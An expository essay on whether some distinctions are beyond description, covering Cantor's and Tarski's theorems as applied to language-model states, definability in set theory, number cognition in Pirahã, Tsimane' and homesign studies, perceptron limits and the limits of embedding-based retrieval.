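| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁: the state's number is even | **no** | yes | no | yes |
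| P₂: it is greater than 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| P₃: it is prime | no | yes | **yes** | no |
| P₄: it is a perfect square | yes | no | no | **yes** |
| D | yes | yes | no | no |

D reverses each answer on the diagonal. Adding D to the list does not help, because the same steps then produce another missing property.

We can list all the finite descriptions, and so all the properties that have one. No list contains every property, so some properties have no finite description.

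This shows that every language with a finite alphabet leaves out some properties, but not that there is a property they all leave out. If a particular property has no description in English, a new word could stand for it, though the enlarged language would still leave out others.

### The states of a language model

Pierucci and colleagues apply the argument to language models. At each point in its computation, a model has an internal state, which is a list of activations. A property is any set of such states, such as those in which a feature related to refusal is active. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states. Every description is a finite string, whether it uses ordinary language, mathematics, code or diagrams turned into symbols. It follows that a model's states have properties that no description picks out. Pierucci and colleagues use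 this to argue that xeno-representations are possible. These are distinctions that a model uses and that humans have no adequate concept for.

The argument is valid, but it assumes almost nothing about the model. A door can stand open at infinitely many angles, so by the same reasoning some properties of its position have no finite description. The argument is therefore not evidence that the model represents distinctions beyond human understanding.

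Pierucci and colleagues accept that most sets of states represent nothing, since many are arbitrary groupings of possible activations or reflect noise. On their account, an internal structure counts as a representation only if it tracks some regularity across contexts and plays a reproducible part in what the model computes. They say only experiments can establish whether any such structure falls outside human concepts.

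### Four units and a hundred units

The argument also needs infinitely many states. A network running on a real computer has only finitely many, because the computer stores each activation with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the strict gap then disappears.

A network with four units, each either on or off, has 2⁴ = 16 states. A property is either true or false of each state, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 properties. We can describe any of them with sixteen binary digits, one for each state. If we put the states in order from 0000 to 1111, the property of having exactly two units on is 0001011001101000. A book of about 350 pages could list every property of this network.

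A network with a hundred binary units has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Listing which states have an arbitrary property would take one binary digit for each state. Storing the list would take nearly a million 20-terabyte hard drives for every person on Earth.

Some of these properties have short descriptions. "Exactly fifty units are on" covers about 10²⁹ states in five words. But most properties can't have a short description in any language, because there are too few short strings. In the four-unit case, there are only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten binary digits, including the empty string, so fewer than 2% of the properties can have descriptions that short. A different language could change which properties have short descriptions, but not the maximum number that can.

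The limit is now a practical one of length. Each part of the description is easy to state, such as "unit 1 is on, unit 2 is off" and so on up to unit 100, but there are too many parts. The full list of distances between grains of sand is beyond us for the same reason.

### Distinctions that a network can compute

Pierucci and colleagues argue that even in the finite case, human descriptions cover only a small part of the ways a model's states could be organised. That is true, but the network is similarly restricted.

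Suppose we connect the hundred units to one more, which turns on when a weighted sum of their values passes a threshold. If the threshold and each of the hundred weights take sixteen binary digits, then 1,616 digits specify exactly which of the 2¹⁰⁰ states turn the new unit on. The unit therefore cannot separate the states in a way that takes 2¹⁰⁰ digits to describe.

A large network's weights and the code that runs them determine its activations for any input, so together they describe every distinction the network computes. This description is feasible to store, since a trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Any property too complicated for a feasible description is therefore also too complicated for the network to compute.

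If the weights in the idealised case can be any real numbers, a weight could have no finite description, and the exact boundary between two classes of states might have none either. We could still state the weight to as many decimal places as we liked, so the lack of a finite description would be a strange reason to say that the distinction itself was beyond us.

Someone who has all of a model's weights may still have no idea what a distinction is about. The counting argument does not address this gap between designation and semantic interpretation, because the descriptions it counts include code and mathematical formulas, which may designate a distinction without interpreting it. A repeatable procedure for finding a xeno-representation would itself be a finite description of it, so any xeno-representation identified this way would be among the properties that have descriptions. Cantor's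 theorem gives no reason to expect that models use any such representations.

### Hofweber's reply

Hofweber considers a similar argument about facts. The real numbers include the whole numbers, the fractions, and other numbers such as √2 and π. Cantor showed that even an infinite list must leave some of them out. For each real number *r*, there is a different fact, that *r* is a real number. An infinite list could include every sentence, so there seem to be more facts than sentences. One sentence can state different facts on different occasions, as "I'll have another one of those" does when speakers point to different things, but Hofweber doubts that pointing helps much with real numbers.

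His reply relies on his assumption that people can in principle refer to any object. If they can, the single sentence "*x*₁ is a real number" states a different fact for each number that fills the gap. He writes this as:

∀*r* ∃*x* ⋁ (that *p*[*x*] is the fact that *r* is a real number)

For every real number, some sentence of our language states the fact that it is a real number, once we fill the gaps in the sentence with suitable objects. The counting argument gets its many facts from there being many objects. On Hofweber's assumption, each extra object also gives people another fact they can state.

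The same reply would deal with the properties of a machine's states, perhaps too easily. A set of states seems to be an object. If people can refer to every object, they can refer to every set of states, and "this state belongs to *x*₁" can then ascribe any property. Hofweber did not want to let people express a property just by referring to it when the property was only a disguised version of an ineffable fact, and it is not obvious why sets should be different. His reply also would not help someone trying to describe a particular model, since they would still need somebody to supply the name.

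Cantor's argument also treats properties as existing whether or not anyone can describe them. Hofweber (2006), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, contrasts this view with one on which properties are only "shadows of predicates". On the second view, "Clinton and Reagan share a property that Nixon lacks" is equivalent to a series of alternatives joined by "or", one for every predicate in the speaker's language. Hofweber treats "I need something" in a similar way. He argues that this view can still allow for properties that present-day English cannot express. But someone who holds it has no reason to start with every possible set of states and then ask how many of them language can describe.

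### Tarski's theorem

Suppose we list all the properties that have English descriptions, in the order of those descriptions. D is then the property that state *n* has if and only if it lacks the property that description *n* picks out. That sentence looks like a finite English description of D, so D should be on the list, but Cantor's proof shows that it isn't. Jules Richard published a puzzle of this kind about real numbers in 1905.

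The phrase "the property that description *n* picks out" is the suspicious part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), mathematicians around 1930 distrusted the notion of definability, and many thought it lay outside mathematics. Tarski wanted to make definability and the related notion of truth precise. He then proved that a consistent language rich enough to describe its own grammar cannot define truth for its own sentences in the way that Davidson's "Snow is white" example requires.

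Arithmetic is rich enough because we can number each formula and turn statements about grammar into statements about numbers. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Some formulas have a gap for a number, as "*x* is even" does. Suppose that the language can also define "true".
2. It can then express this formula: "Putting *x* into the gap in formula number *x* produces a sentence that is not true."
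3. This formula has a number too. Suppose it is 5,000. Putting 5,000 into its gap gives the sentence L: "Putting 5,000 into the gap in formula number 5,000 produces a sentence that is not true."
4. But the sentence that this produces is L. So L in effect states that L is not true.
5. By Tarski's requirement, L is true if and only if what it states is so. Therefore L is true if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction.

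The language cannot define "true" for its own sentences. A richer language can define truth for those sentences without contradiction, because the liar sentence L would need a word for "true" that the first language lacks.

The theorem also applies to the notion of a description picking out an object. Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory*, shows how to define truth in terms of this notion. Take any sentence, such as "7 is prime", and form the description "7 is prime, and *x* has no members". Only the empty set has no members, so the description picks out the empty set if 7 is prime and nothing otherwise. The sentence is therefore true if and only if the description picks out the empty set. If we could define, within a language, which of its descriptions picks out which object, we could also define the language's truth within it, which Tarski proved impossible.

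So the sentence that seemed to describe D belongs to a richer language than the one whose descriptions we listed. Speakers of the richer language can describe D, but the same argument produces another property that they cannot. This resembles Russell's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can describe what the one below it cannot.

### Numbers without definitions

Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, discuss what they call the math-tea argument, because people might make it over tea in a mathematics department. There are too many real numbers to list, but we can list all the definitions, so there must be real numbers that nobody can define. (Hamkins's eight-year-old son Horatio disagreed, and offered to describe any number that anyone told him. He could hardly lose, since to tell him a number is already to describe it.)

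A number is definable if some formula is true of that number and no other. Which numbers are definable depends on the vocabulary. If we can say only that one point on the number line comes before another, no number is definable, because shifting every point by the same amount preserves their order. If we add 0, 1, addition and multiplication, we can define all the algebraic numbers on the line, but no others. These are the solutions to equations built from whole numbers and powers of *x*. For example, √2 is the positive number whose square is 2. π is not algebraic, but if we also add the sine function, we can define it as the smallest positive number whose sine is 0.

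The number line has stayed the same while its vocabulary has changed, and π has become definable. By that check, the limit was in the vocabulary. (It would be cheating to add a symbol for π and define π as whatever the symbol stands for, much as it is cheating to call an ineffable fact "Omega".)

In each of these cases the math-tea argument is correct, and some numbers remain undefinable. But mathematicians can also define numbers using the whole of set theory, which covers nearly all of ordinary mathematics. The argument then needs a way to match each definition with the number it defines, and Tarski's theorem implies that the language of set theory cannot express that matching.

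Hamkins and colleagues show that there may be no undefinable numbers at all, a more serious problem than set theory being unable to prove by counting that they exist. A model of set theory is a collection of objects, with a relation of membership between them, that satisfies the standard axioms. If those axioms are consistent, they have models in which every object is definable, including every real number. Logicians call such models pointwise definable. John Myhill made essentially the same observation in 1952 and concluded that the counting argument was fallacious.

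To construct such a model, we can start with a model whose objects have a definable order, so that whenever some objects satisfy a formula, one of them comes first. We then remove every object that has no definition. Whenever the axioms require something of a certain kind to exist, the first thing of that kind is definable, so we have kept it. The remaining objects therefore still satisfy the axioms, and each has the same definition as before.

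Cantor's theorem follows from the axioms, so it is true in this model that nobody can list the real numbers. In the model, this means that no object in the model is such a list. Yet each of the model's real numbers has a definition, so we can list them from outside the model by listing their definitions. If the model contained our list, Cantor's method would produce a real number in the model that was not on the list and therefore had no definition. But every real number in the model has a definition, so the model does not contain the list.

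The math-tea argument is not an ordinary proof from the axioms of set theory, because the conclusion of such a proof would be true in every model, and this one is false in these models. According to Hamkins and colleagues, if a model contains a way to match definitions with the numbers they define, some of its real numbers are undefinable. There are models of this kind too, so the axioms do not settle whether there are undefinable numbers.

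### The number, the language and the universe

Someone who believes in a single true universe of sets may find this unconvincing. From outside, we can list everything in a pointwise definable model, so the model must be missing most of the real numbers. They might say that the full universe contains too many real numbers to define them all.

Some real numbers may have no definition in the language of set theory, but stating this requires a richer language that can express truth in the whole universe of sets. With suitable axioms for that language, we can use Cantor's method to define a real number that has no definition in the original language. We can repeat the argument for the richer language, but we will never reach a number that we can show to be undefinable in every language.

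Hamkins also questions whether anyone could know that they were in the full universe. A collection that is too large to list in one model may be listable in a larger one. He suggests that, for all we know, what we call the universe of sets could be listed in a larger universe that we cannot reach.

He proves that every model whose objects we can list from outside, even one with undefinable real numbers, has a pointwise definable extension. The extension adds new sets without changing the members of the old ones, so the old real numbers stay the same. The language also stays the same, so a number that had no definition gains one because of the added sets.

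This suggests that whether a number is definable depends on the number, the language and everything else in the universe that the language describes. π was undefinable until we enriched the vocabulary, while in Hamkins's result the vocabulary stays the same and the universe grows.

The simplest examples come from arithmetic, whose axioms have models with extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The mathematician W. Hugh Woodin discovered a computer program that prints nothing when run for any ordinary number of steps, but may print something when run for one of these extra numbers of steps. For any number in a given model, there is a larger model in which that number is the last one the program prints. In the larger model, the phrase "the last number that the program prints" defines that number, even if no phrase defined it in the original model.

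## People whose language has no exact number words

Adding the sine function to a formal language makes π definable in it, but mathematicians could already think about π before they added it. Whether a missing word can keep a person from having a thought is an empirical question, and psychologists have studied it with people who have few or no number words.

Linguistic relativity, or the Whorfian hypothesis, is the idea that people's language affects how they think. It is named after Benjamin Lee Whorf, the linguist Davidson discussed for his claims about Hopi. On weak versions, a language makes some distinctions easier to notice or remember, while on the strongest version it makes certain thoughts impossible for its speakers. Number makes a good test because participants don't have to say anything. An experimenter can put nine spools of thread on a table, ask for the same number of balloons,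 and see whether participants put out nine.

Without counting, people can tell exactly how many objects are in a group of up to three or four, and they can estimate the size of larger groups, with errors that grow in proportion to the size. Infants and monkeys show similar abilities. The question is therefore whether people without number words can give exact answers for groups of five or more.

### Batteries, spools and balloons

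The Pirahã mainly hunt and gather along the Maici River in Brazil, and almost all of them speak only Pirahã. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) described their language as having words for roughly one, two and many. He tested seven adults, though four men provided most of the data. In the simplest task, he laid out a row of up to ten batteries and asked the participant to match it. Participants were right about 75% of the time with the largest rows. They did much worse when his row ran at a right angle to theirs, or when he showed them the objects for only a second. In another task, he hid a sweet in a box with some fish drawn on the lid, then brought it out beside a box with one fish more or fewer and asked which held the sweet. Even with three fish against four, participants rarely did better than chance.

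In the matching tasks, their average answer was almost exactly right, and the spread was about 15% of the number of objects, much the same as for college students who estimate without counting, so they were not guessing. Gordon concluded that people with no counting system cannot represent exact quantities even as small as four or five, and called this "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

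One of his own results fits poorly with this. When he spaced the batteries unevenly, participants matched sets of seven to ten almost perfectly, even though they had no words for those numbers. They probably copied one small cluster at a time.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, asked Pirahã speakers how many spools of thread they saw. When the researchers added spools one at a time, speakers used *hói* for a single spool, as if it meant "one". When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", so Pirahã apparently has no word even for "one".

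The same researchers also demonstrated matching tasks to fourteen adults, then had them do the tasks with spools and uninflated balloons. Participants matched a visible row almost perfectly. They made many more errors when the spools were hidden behind a folder, dropped one by one into a cup, or laid out in a line leading away from them. Frank and colleagues suspected that Gordon's participants had made mistakes with visible rows because batteries roll about on an uneven surface.

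That cannot be the whole explanation. In *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, Caleb Everett (2013) reports a third study, which he did with the linguist Keren Madora. (Frank worked with a different Everett, the linguist Daniel.) They also used spools and balloons, but tested fourteen other Pirahã adults, who made many errors even when the rows were visible.

| Task | Correct trials, Frank and colleagues | Correct trials, Everett |
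|---|---|---|
| Visible row, evenly spaced | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Visible row, unevenly spaced | 50 of 56 | not tested |
| Row at a right angle | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden row | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped into a cup | 12 of 36 | not tested |

Everett's explanation is that Madora had earlier lived in the village that Frank and colleagues visited, where she made up number words and taught people to count. But if those villagers had learned to count, they should have done better than the other group on the tasks where counting helps most, the right-angle and hidden rows. The two groups had identical scores on those tasks. The villagers also used none of Madora's words when Frank and colleagues asked them how many spools there were. Her lessons included practice at recognising quantities, which may have helped the villagers match visible rows even if they did not retain the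 words.

*The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, from the MIT laboratory of Edward Gibson, who worked on the 2008 study, offers another explanation, that participants who made errors may have thought roughly the same number was enough. Everett replies that he had a fluent translator and that people who misunderstood the task would not have made such regular errors. Regular errors do rule out complete confusion, but we would also expect them from people who thought they were supposed to estimate.

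### A concept or a tool

Frank and colleagues conclude that number words do not create the idea of exact quantity. The people they tested behaved as though a row with one extra balloon was wrong, even when the row was long. They describe number words as a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantities across time and space. Someone who has counted nine spools needs to remember only the word "nine" after the spools are gone.

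The researchers who studied the Pirahã are cautious about what their participants' success shows. A person can match a visible row by putting one balloon next to each spool, without representing how many spools there are. The studies suggest that people without number words can know that one more object makes a difference, but not that they can represent a group as having exactly nine members.

An experiment with English speakers provides some support for the tool view. According to the MIT page, they behaved somewhat like Pirahã speakers when they did matching tasks while their verbal resources were occupied. Their culture and schooling had not changed, so being able to use words during the task must help. But they had learned to count long before, so the experiment can't show whether they could have acquired the concept of nine without words.

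### Adults who live among people who count

The Pirahã differ from college students in much more than vocabulary. According to KUNC's *Without Language, Large Numbers Don't Add Up* (2011), critics of the early studies pointed out that the Amazonian groups did not use money or need exact numbers. Perhaps their way of life explained both the missing words and the errors.

*Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) tried to separate the two by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua. They could not hear Spanish and had never had the chance to learn a sign language, so they communicated with their families through their own gestures, called homesigns. They had jobs, earned money and could tell which of two banknotes was worth more. For comparison, the researchers tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

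The homesigners used their fingers to communicate about number, but often inaccurately. One held up nine fingers when describing ten sheep. When they could look at cards for as long as they liked, they always showed the right number of fingers for one, two or three items, but on only 44% of trials with more than three. In six matching tasks, they were right 93% of the time with up to three items and 33% of the time with more. The hearing adults and the signers scored 91% and 94% on the larger sets, usually by counting.

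A further task suggests that the homesigners understood what an exact number is. An experimenter put some objects in a box and held up that many fingers. If she then only stirred the objects, or took one out and put it back, the homesigners nearly always repeated her gesture. If she removed one object or doubled the number of objects, they never repeated it, and they usually changed it in the right direction. They seem to have known that the box held a definite number of objects, without having a reliable way to find or express that number.

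So living among people who count is not enough to make someone good at exact quantities. The study does not show that the homesigners' difficulty came from lacking number words in particular, because they had grown up without any conventional language. Spaepen and colleagues say that other features of language might matter, and that a tally system or an abacus might serve instead of words.

Flaherty and Senghas (2011), in *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, tested a larger group of thirty deaf and ten hearing people and also concluded that living in a numerate culture is not enough. However, according to a project page from Columbia University, some of the deaf adults could work out the exact size of large sets in certain situations even though they had no memorised list of number words, so such a list may not be the only way to do this.

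### How high each person can count

The Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, have number words up to a hundred, but many adults know only some of them. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) compared how high thirty adults could count with how well they could match quantities. Half could count to between 6 and 20, and the other half past 40, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words*.

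Each participant saw a line of pebbles and had to make another line with the same number, either parallel to the first or at a right angle to it. The next line was longer after a correct answer and shorter after an error. When the lines were at a right angle, the low-counters lost track between 7 and 11 pebbles and the high-counters after about 28. Each person's errors began at or below the highest number they could count to. Trafton (2022), in *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, explains that someone who could count to 10 would start making errors at eight or nine, and someone who could count to 15 at 13 or 14.

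This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Amazonian villagers and American students, because all the participants belong to one society. Schooling or familiarity with tests might explain why high-counters do better overall, but neither obviously explains why a person's errors begin near the last number word that person knows.

Pitt and colleagues call their evidence "unambiguous", which is too strong. Nobody assigned people at random to learn more number words, and adults who often deal with quantities may both learn more of these words and get better at matching. The low-counters also started only two pebbles below their highest count, so many of their trials fell close to the predicted limit, although the high-counters, who started at ten, got far beyond their starting point. Low-counters were also right only 70% of the time with parallel lines of more than five pebbles, which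 people can match without counting, so a lack of number words doesn't easily explain those errors.

Even on the most favourable reading, people may need some system of symbols, but not necessarily words. Gibson himself told Trafton that fingers would be enough.

### Small samples and strange requests

All these studies are small, and the four homesigners cannot represent everyone who grows up without a language. But the findings do not depend on a single sample. Three groups of Pirahã adults and the homesigners all had trouble when a task required more than matching a visible row. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (*Science*, 2004) reports that speakers of Mundurukú, who have no words for numbers beyond five, could compare and add large quantities approximately but failed at exact arithmetic above four or five.

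Unfamiliar tasks are a more serious worry. The MIT page describes an attempt to have Pirahã participants choose between two piles of sweets, such as five sweets and six. All four people who tried it asked what other goods the researchers had, and then why they couldn't have all the sweets. Each then took the nearest pile. An experimenter who recorded only the choices might have concluded that they could not tell five from six. Demonstrations and training trials reduce but cannot remove the risk of this mistake.

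Other researchers doubt that people need words to represent exact numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of children in northern Australia who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which lack words for large exact numbers. They did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, relying on spatial strategies that the Melbourne children rarely used. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that number words are necessary for representing exact numbers, and it fits the view that they are one of several tools for doing so.

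Le, Schneider and Barner (2025), in *The Development of Cardinal Extension*, found that young children who could count out large sets correctly often gave the same number word to two sets that differed by one item. They suggest that learning to count may be necessary for understanding exact equality but is not enough. Research with Tsimane' children, described on the MIT page, casts doubt on whether it is necessary, since some children who had not mastered counting already understood exact equality.

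The most recent fieldwork, reported in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues, 2026), found that Awetý, another Amazonian language, has exactly twenty number expressions, based on hands and feet. Linguists had previously reported settled words only for numbers up to five or ten. The expression for twenty means "our feet are complete". Twelve speakers matched visible sets of up to twenty blocks with about 95% accuracy or better, and did nearly as well when matching blocks to recorded knocks. Their scores did not differ reliably from those of twelve Portuguese speakers, though the samples were too small to show that the groups were equally good. All the Awetý speakers said that they could not count past twenty in their language. The researchers did not test them with 21 to 30 blocks, which would have been a good way to find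 out whether their exact matching also stopped at twenty.

### Teaching someone to count

There can be nine spools even if nobody present has a word for nine. If people can keep track of them only after learning to count, the limit was in their framework rather than in the spools. The Tsimane' results suggest this, but they compare different adults, and nobody has yet randomly assigned some adults to learn number words and others not to.

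The kind of limit depends on what number words add. A person with a perfect memory could recall a hidden row and put down a balloon for each spool without ever representing the total. So the difficulty with hidden rows may be a practical limit, which number words overcome by reducing the row to one easily remembered item. Being unable to say or think that there are exactly nine spools would be a limit of the framework. Gordon calls Pirahã "incommensurate" with languages that have counting systems, but it is far from the wholly untranslatable language that Davidson considered. The gap is local and one-way, since English speakers can explain fairly well how *hói* works.

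People regularly bridge this gap. According to the MIT page, Tsimane' children learn to count in the same stages as children in industrialised countries, but later, at about age eight on average. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes Amazonian peoples who traditionally had few number words and have recently borrowed Spanish ones or invented their own, partly because of economic pressure.

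The Pirahã are a harder case, because many attempts to teach them mathematics have failed. Caleb Everett attributes this to a lack of interest, and thinks they would do very well if they learned number words as children. In Scientific American's *Don't Count on It*, Daniel Everett gives some idea of why they might not be interested. When people are getting into a canoe, nobody says there is room for three more, but they do speak up when it is so full that it might sink.

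Under the incommunicability test, a fact is ineffable for us only if someone who grasps it could not convey it to us, however hard they tried. A failure due only to a pupil's lack of interest does not count. A person who can count can teach someone else to count and then convey to them that there are nine spools on the table. Exact numbers are therefore not ineffable for anyone who can learn to count, even if their language now has no words for them.

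## Neural networks with provable limits, and networks that agree

It is hard to teach people new number words without also giving them practice with quantities. But in a small neural network, we can change only one part, and sometimes we can prove that the network could not have done a task before the change.

### Exclusive-or in four inequalities

A perceptron is a simple artificial neuron from the 1950s. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and turns on if the total is greater than a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it must turn on when exactly one input is 1. That requires four things:

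1. When both inputs are 0, it stays off, so 0 ≤ *t*.
2. When only *x*₁ is 1, it turns on, so *w*₁ > *t*.
3. When only *x*₂ is 1, it turns on, so *w*₂ > *t*.
4. When both inputs are 1, it stays off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. By the first, *t* is not negative, so 2*t* is at least *t* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*. This contradicts the fourth inequality, so no weights will work, and more training or more precise arithmetic would not help. A perceptron can compute fourteen of the sixteen ways to assign "on" or "off" to the four possible pairs of inputs. The exceptions are exclusive-or and its opposite, which is on when the inputs are equal.

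The perceptron can compute exclusive-or if it is given a third input, the product *x*₁*x*₂, which is 1 only when both original inputs are 1. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of ½ gives the correct output for each. The product adds no information about the world, since *x*₁ and *x*₂ determine it. It changed only what the perceptron could combine, so the limit was in the perceptron's framework.

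A second perceptron can compute the product. With weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1½, it turns on only when both inputs are 1, so its output equals their product. Connecting it to the first perceptron makes a small two-layer network.

### The document that can never come first

Many search systems turn every document into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. When someone types a query, the system turns it into a vector of the same length. It multiplies each number in the query's vector by the number in the same position in a document's vector and adds up the results to get a score, called the dot product. The documents with the highest scores come first.

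Suppose each vector has only one number, and three documents have the values 1, 2 and 3. A query *q* gives them scores of *q*, 2*q* and 3*q*. The third document scores highest when *q* is positive, the first scores highest when *q* is negative, and all three tie when *q* is zero. The middle document can never come first, even if it answers the query perfectly.

We can remove this limit by giving each document a second number, the square of the first. The documents are then at (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the query (4, −1) gives them scores of 3, 4 and 3. More generally, the query (2*c*, −1) gives the document at *x* a score of 2*cx* − *x*². This equals *c*² − (*x* − *c*)², which is highest when *x* is *c*. So two numbers are enough to put any one document first, even if there are a million.

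Queries often have several right answers. To return the documents at *a* and *b*, we can use the score −(*x* − *a*)²(*x* − *b*)², which is zero at *a* and *b* and negative everywhere else. Expanding it gives multiples of *x*, *x*², *x*³ and *x*⁴, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. Four numbers per document are therefore enough to return any pair from a collection of any size, and by the same method 2*k* numbers are enough for any set of *k* documents. Wang, Yin and colleagues show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that the embedding length needed depends on *k* but not on the number of documents.

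However, the right documents may score only slightly higher than the others, and a system that stores its numbers with limited precision could lose the difference in rounding.

### How much room a gap takes

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, therefore asked what happens if the right documents must win clearly. They scale every vector to length 1 and require each right document to beat each wrong one by at least 2γ. They prove that if a system can return every set of *k* documents in this way, then:

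number of sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

Here *d* is how many numbers each vector contains. Every set needs its own query vector, and the proof shows that any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the total volume of the small balls with the volume of the large one gives the formula. Short descriptions are limited in a similar way, because there is a finite number of them.

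If the required gap is 0.2, each extra number multiplies the maximum by eleven. For a million documents, returning every pair takes at least 12 numbers, and every set of ten takes at least 52. For sets of a thousand, the formula gives 3,296, which is close to the 4,096 numbers in the longest vectors researchers commonly use.

That last figure is misleading. Wang and colleagues show that when the documents greatly outnumber *k*, no vectors of any length can guarantee a gap of more than about 1/√*k*, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible for sets of more than about 25. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that the length needed for roughly the largest possible gap grows in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of documents. Because of the logarithm, doubling a large collection adds only a little to the length, which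 helps explain how vectors of about a thousand numbers can serve collections of billions.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT to see whether real systems have trouble. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Every query has exactly two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

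The task is trivial for a patient person, but systems that use one vector per document did very badly. The table shows the percentage of right answers that appeared in the first two results and in the first hundred.

| System | Method | First 2 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | one vector | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | one vector | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever | one vector | 3.0 | 18.9 |
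| GTE-ModernColBERT | many vectors | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | matching keywords | 85.7 | 93.6 |

When the researchers gave the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Pro the 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly. BM25, which matches keywords, scored almost 90% lower on a version of the small test that replaced words such as "glasses" with synonyms, and did worse than most of the single-vector systems.

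Weller and colleagues see the results as evidence that the number of entries in each vector fundamentally limits these systems, and systems with more entries per vector did generally score higher. But their theorem cannot explain the scores, because for about a thousand sets and a gap of 0.2 it requires only three entries, while the systems in the table had thousands. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that five entries are enough to represent all the right answers in LIMIT. This is the construction with powers of *x*, plus one entry so that the vectors can be scaled to length 1. Its gap may be tiny, however, since for 46 documents the analysis by Bangachev and colleagues guarantees a margin of only about one hundred-millionth.

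Weller and colleagues had also tried to find the best possible vectors by having a computer adjust them directly, using the right answers. With 12 numbers per vector, the computer found vectors that worked for every pair from 46 documents. With five, it failed at 14 documents, although suitable vectors of that length exist for any number of documents. They extrapolated from such failures to predict that even 4,096 numbers would be too few for web search. But the failures show only that this method did not find a solution. Bangachev and colleagues succeeded with much shorter vectors by having the computer minimise a different formula.

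### Good vectors that systems do not find

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible sources of failure by keeping a system's document vectors fixed and searching for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, including LIMIT, the best query vectors would retrieve at least 95% of the right answers. The vectors that the systems produced for new queries mostly retrieved less than half.

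Even after training on similar queries, two search systems fell well short of what their vectors could represent. Wikum and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 Embedding on some of the LIMIT queries. It answered those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right answers to the rest. S and colleagues raised the share of right answers in the first ten results from about 1% to about 40%, but their system then did much worse on an ordinary search test. The figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different training data and measures of success.

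Systems with many vectors per document did much better. They typically keep a vector for each word or part of a word and match each part of the query with the closest part of the document. This matching suits a test about lists of likes, where a single item decides whether a document is relevant. After training, one such system found 99.8% of the right answers to new LIMIT queries.

For some other tasks, the limit of single vectors is provable. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs collections for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank every right document above every wrong one, while a modest number of vectors per document is enough. So representing each document by one vector does impose a limit, but LIMIT is a poor example of it.

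### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Around 1989, mathematicians began to prove universal approximation theorems. In a typical version, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, some network stays within that margin of the function over the whole range. The network needs only one hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the output, but that layer may have to be very large.

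The single-input case shows why this works. A common type of unit outputs 0 until its input reaches a certain point, after which its output rises in a straight line. A network can produce any zigzag by adding up units with different starting points and slopes, and a zigzag with enough corners can follow any curve closely.

A zigzag also solves exclusive-or. Let *s* be the number of inputs that are 1, and let max(*a*, 0) mean *a* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units are enough to compute:

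1 − 2 max(*s*, 0) + 4 max(*s* − 1, 0)

This equals 1 when *s* is 0, −1 when *s* is 1, and 1 when *s* is 2, so it is negative only when exactly one input is 1. Wikum and colleagues use a longer zigzag to compute parity, which is whether the number of inputs equal to 1 is odd or even. Each extra input requires only one more hidden unit.

The theorems therefore rule out limits like the perceptron's for large enough networks. But they concern only functions of the inputs a network receives. If a network gets its pictures from the black-and-white camera, no number of hidden units will let it tell the red ball from the green one. The theorems also do not guarantee that a network of a given size is large enough, or that training will find the right weights.

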